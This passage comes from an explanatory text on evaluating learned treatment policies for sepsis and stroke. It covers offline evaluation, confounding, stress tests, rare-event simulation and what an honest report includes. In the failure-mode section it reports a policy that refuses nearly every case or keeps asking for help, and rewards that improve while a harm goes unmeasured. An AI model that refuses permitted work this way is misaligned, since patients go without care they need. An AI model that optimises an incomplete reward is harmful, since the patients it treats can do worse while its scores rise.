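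Gottesman and colleagues found that learned sepsis policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all of these patients aggressively and many had died, so the policies recommended an option that doctors had hardly tried. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) reports the same bias against aggressive treatment.

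Differences in patients' severity can also bias the comparison through the reward. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained programs to choose clot-preventing drugs, using the records of 44,894 patients from a larger Korean stroke registry. The effective sample size was only about 94 patients (0.21%), so Rhee relied mainly on fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate model to predict a policy's return. With a reward based on disability after three months and early deterioration, the learned policy seemed to beat the doctors by 0.0101, a highly significant difference. When Rhee subtracted the outcome predicted from each patient's condition on arrival, the advantage fell to 0.0025, which chance could easily explain.

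Rhee estimates that the subtraction may also remove about a quarter of any real treatment effect, but the advantage fell by three quarters. The result had earlier passed a standard sensitivity check, the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain a result away. That check covers only hidden influences on the choice of treatment, so it couldn't detect severity that was already part of the reward.

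### What the sepsis studies could show

Sepsis has become the standard test case for learned treatment policies, partly because detailed intensive-care records are public. The AI Clinician, a well-known program from 2018, learned from these records how to dose fluid and vasopressors. In *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition*, Festor, Luise and colleagues (2021) added separate estimates of chance and ignorance to such a program. They proposed using these estimates to show doctors a confidence score for the recommendation and a warning when the patient's course was hard to predict.

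Estimated ignorance was highest in rarely visited states, as it should be. But this was a proof of concept on past records, so it could show that the estimate was sensible but not that doctors who saw it would treat patients better.

In a later, larger study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a program to decide when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, to the usual norepinephrine. The program maximised expected return without a risk measure, but evaluating it raises the same problems. They tested the rule it learned on records of 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals. The rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of these patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. Using importance weighting, they estimated that the rule would do better than the doctors had, and the odds of death were 19% lower when care matched the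 rule.

Several details weaken the result. Among patients for whom both the rule and the doctors chose vasopressin, only 14% received it in the hour that the rule recommended. The association with mortality was no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues used two-hour steps, gave the parts of the reward equal weight or lowered γ from 0.99 to 0.95. An unrecorded factor that raised both the chance of following the rule and the risk of death by about 46% could explain the association away. That is a small effect for an illness whose severity is hard to record fully. In *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, Rimawi (2025) reports that survival depended on how severe the sepsis was when vasopressin began, not on the exact timing.

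Average results can also hide failures in the cases where advice matters most. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an AI system on records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations were better than the doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 physicians six complex cases. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56% of the time, but would have chosen it only 32% of the time if they had always followed the advice. Patients receive the treatment a doctor chooses after seeing the advice, so evaluating the program alone doesn't measure the policy that is applied to them.

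The retrospective studies gave good reasons to test earlier vasopressin, but couldn't show that following the rule would save lives. Showing that takes a randomised trial, which would need about 1,500 patients in each group to detect a fall in mortality from 40% to 35%. Early prospective studies of the AI Clinician have more modest aims. They can catch obviously bad doses and practical problems, but are far too small to measure an effect on deaths. FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* lists an observational study with an estimated 15 participants. Even if none of them suffered a given harm, the upper bound on its probability would be 18%. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study* describes a pilot in which doctors say whether they would intervene if the AI's dose were about to be given automatically.

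### Stress tests and rare-event simulation

A stress test puts a policy into difficult conditions on purpose. For the hospital, these could include a much more dangerous drug and slow feedback:

| Conditions | Treat all ten | Treat until the first harm |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1, immediate results | 2 | 1.3 |
| p = 0.5, immediate results | −30 | −6.0 |
| p = 0.5, results after each five patients | −30 | −15.5 |
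| p = 0.5, results after all ten patients | −30 | −30 |

The numbers are expected returns. The stopping rule protects well against a value of p that the hospital never considered, but only if harms appear quickly. If they take longer to appear than the programme lasts, the rule gives no protection.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied a similar idea to the AI Clinician. No good simulator of sepsis exists, so they used past records and asked experts to define four hazards, such as giving no vasopressors and little fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure. Across 984,269 decision points, doctors took one of the hazardous actions 21,489 times, and the AI Clinician would have done so 20,079 times. Retraining it with a penalty for these actions reduced its total to 18,929, whereas a rule that blocked those doses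 would have prevented all of them.

A stress test can also include people. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors examined six simulated sepsis patients and received AI recommendations, some of which were deliberately unsafe.

A stress test doesn't reveal how likely its conditions are. Rare-event simulation estimates the probability of a bad result by making it more common in the simulator and then correcting for the change. Suppose the hospital wants the probability of six or more harms in ten uses when p = 0.1. The answer is about 1 in 6,800, so ordinary simulation would need about 2.7 million runs to estimate it with a standard error of 5%. If the simulator uses p = 0.6 instead, about 63% of runs have six or more harms. A run with k harms gets the weight

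(0.1/0.6)ᵏ × (0.9/0.4)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

which is how much less likely that run would be with the true p. About 1,000 weighted runs then give the same precision. This is importance weighting again, but here the designer chooses the sampling probabilities, so the bad events can be made common.

The result is precise only for the simulated world. In the UNKNOWN version, six or more harms are about 22 times as likely. If there were also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a contaminated batch that harmed all ten patients, the probability of six or more harms with p = 0.1 would be almost eight times as high. A simulator that treats patients as independent will never include such a batch, however many runs it makes. A stress test will also miss it unless someone thinks to test for it.

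Simulation can still reveal mistakes that testing on records misses. Many sepsis programs learn from data grouped into equal time steps, although doctors make decisions at irregular times. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* used a simulated trial to show that such programs adapt poorly to irregular timing. Testing them on records grouped the same way can't detect this problem.

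### How the design fails and how each failure shows

**The uncertainty set leaves out the true model.** Results then keep falling outside the predictions of every model in the set. If the hospital allows only p = 0 and p = 0.2, it should doubt the set after three of the first four patients are harmed, because even p = 0.2 produces three or more harms in four patients less than 3% of the time. A narrow posterior doesn't show that the set contains the true model, since data can strongly favour one wrong model over another.

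A tail estimate based on a handful of runs changes sharply when the designer removes one run or repeats the simulation. Suppose the three worst of 20 simulated programmes have five, three and three harms. CVaR at 10% is −22, but without the worst programme it would be −14. Benchmarks that report only an average cost can't reveal this problem.

**Caution prevents useful action.** The policy refuses nearly every case or keeps asking for help. A test that counts only harms would give a perfect score to a hospital that treats nobody. The remedy is to test the policy under a favourable model as well. If the treatment is harmless, a policy that treats nobody loses 10.

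**The reward leaves out a harm.** This failure is the hardest to notice because every score based on the reward can improve while patients do worse. It shows only in outcomes that the reward doesn't include. The vasopressin program's reward included death, blood pressure and the dose of norepinephrine, but the records didn't cover survivors' later mental or physical function. Vasopressin also reduces the need for norepinephrine, so part of the reward could rise without any benefit that a patient would notice. Somebody should therefore track complaints, late effects and other outcomes not used in training.

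### What an honest report includes

A reader should be able to see how much of the conclusion comes from data and how much from assumptions. For that, the report needs:

- the number of independent runs or patients, the number of harms, and the upper bound on the probability of harm
- the mean and the tail measure, each with its margin of error, and the number of runs in the tail
- the risk measure, level and limits that the team chose before the test, along with the results for other reasonable choices
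- for past records, the effective sample size and the likely confounders that the records leave out
- results for the hardest cases separately, and for other time steps, rewards and descriptions of the patient's state
- how often the policy refused to act or asked for help, and what that cost
- the hazards that the team tested, those it considered but didn't test, and who drew up the list

The way a patient's state is described can greatly change which treatments a policy recommends. Gottesman and colleagues grouped the same sepsis patients into 100 clusters from several random starting points, and the resulting policies matched the first one on only 26% of treatments. Reporting just one of those policies would have hidden how much its recommendations depended on the random starting point.

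If ten patients were treated without harm, the hospital would report that result, along with an upper bound of 26% on the risk of harm and the break-even risk of 12.5%. Judged by expected return, these data alone don't justify treating an eleventh patient. The argument for treating one depends on the belief that p is either 0 or 0.2, which makes the next use worth about 0.84, so the hospital should explain where that belief came from.
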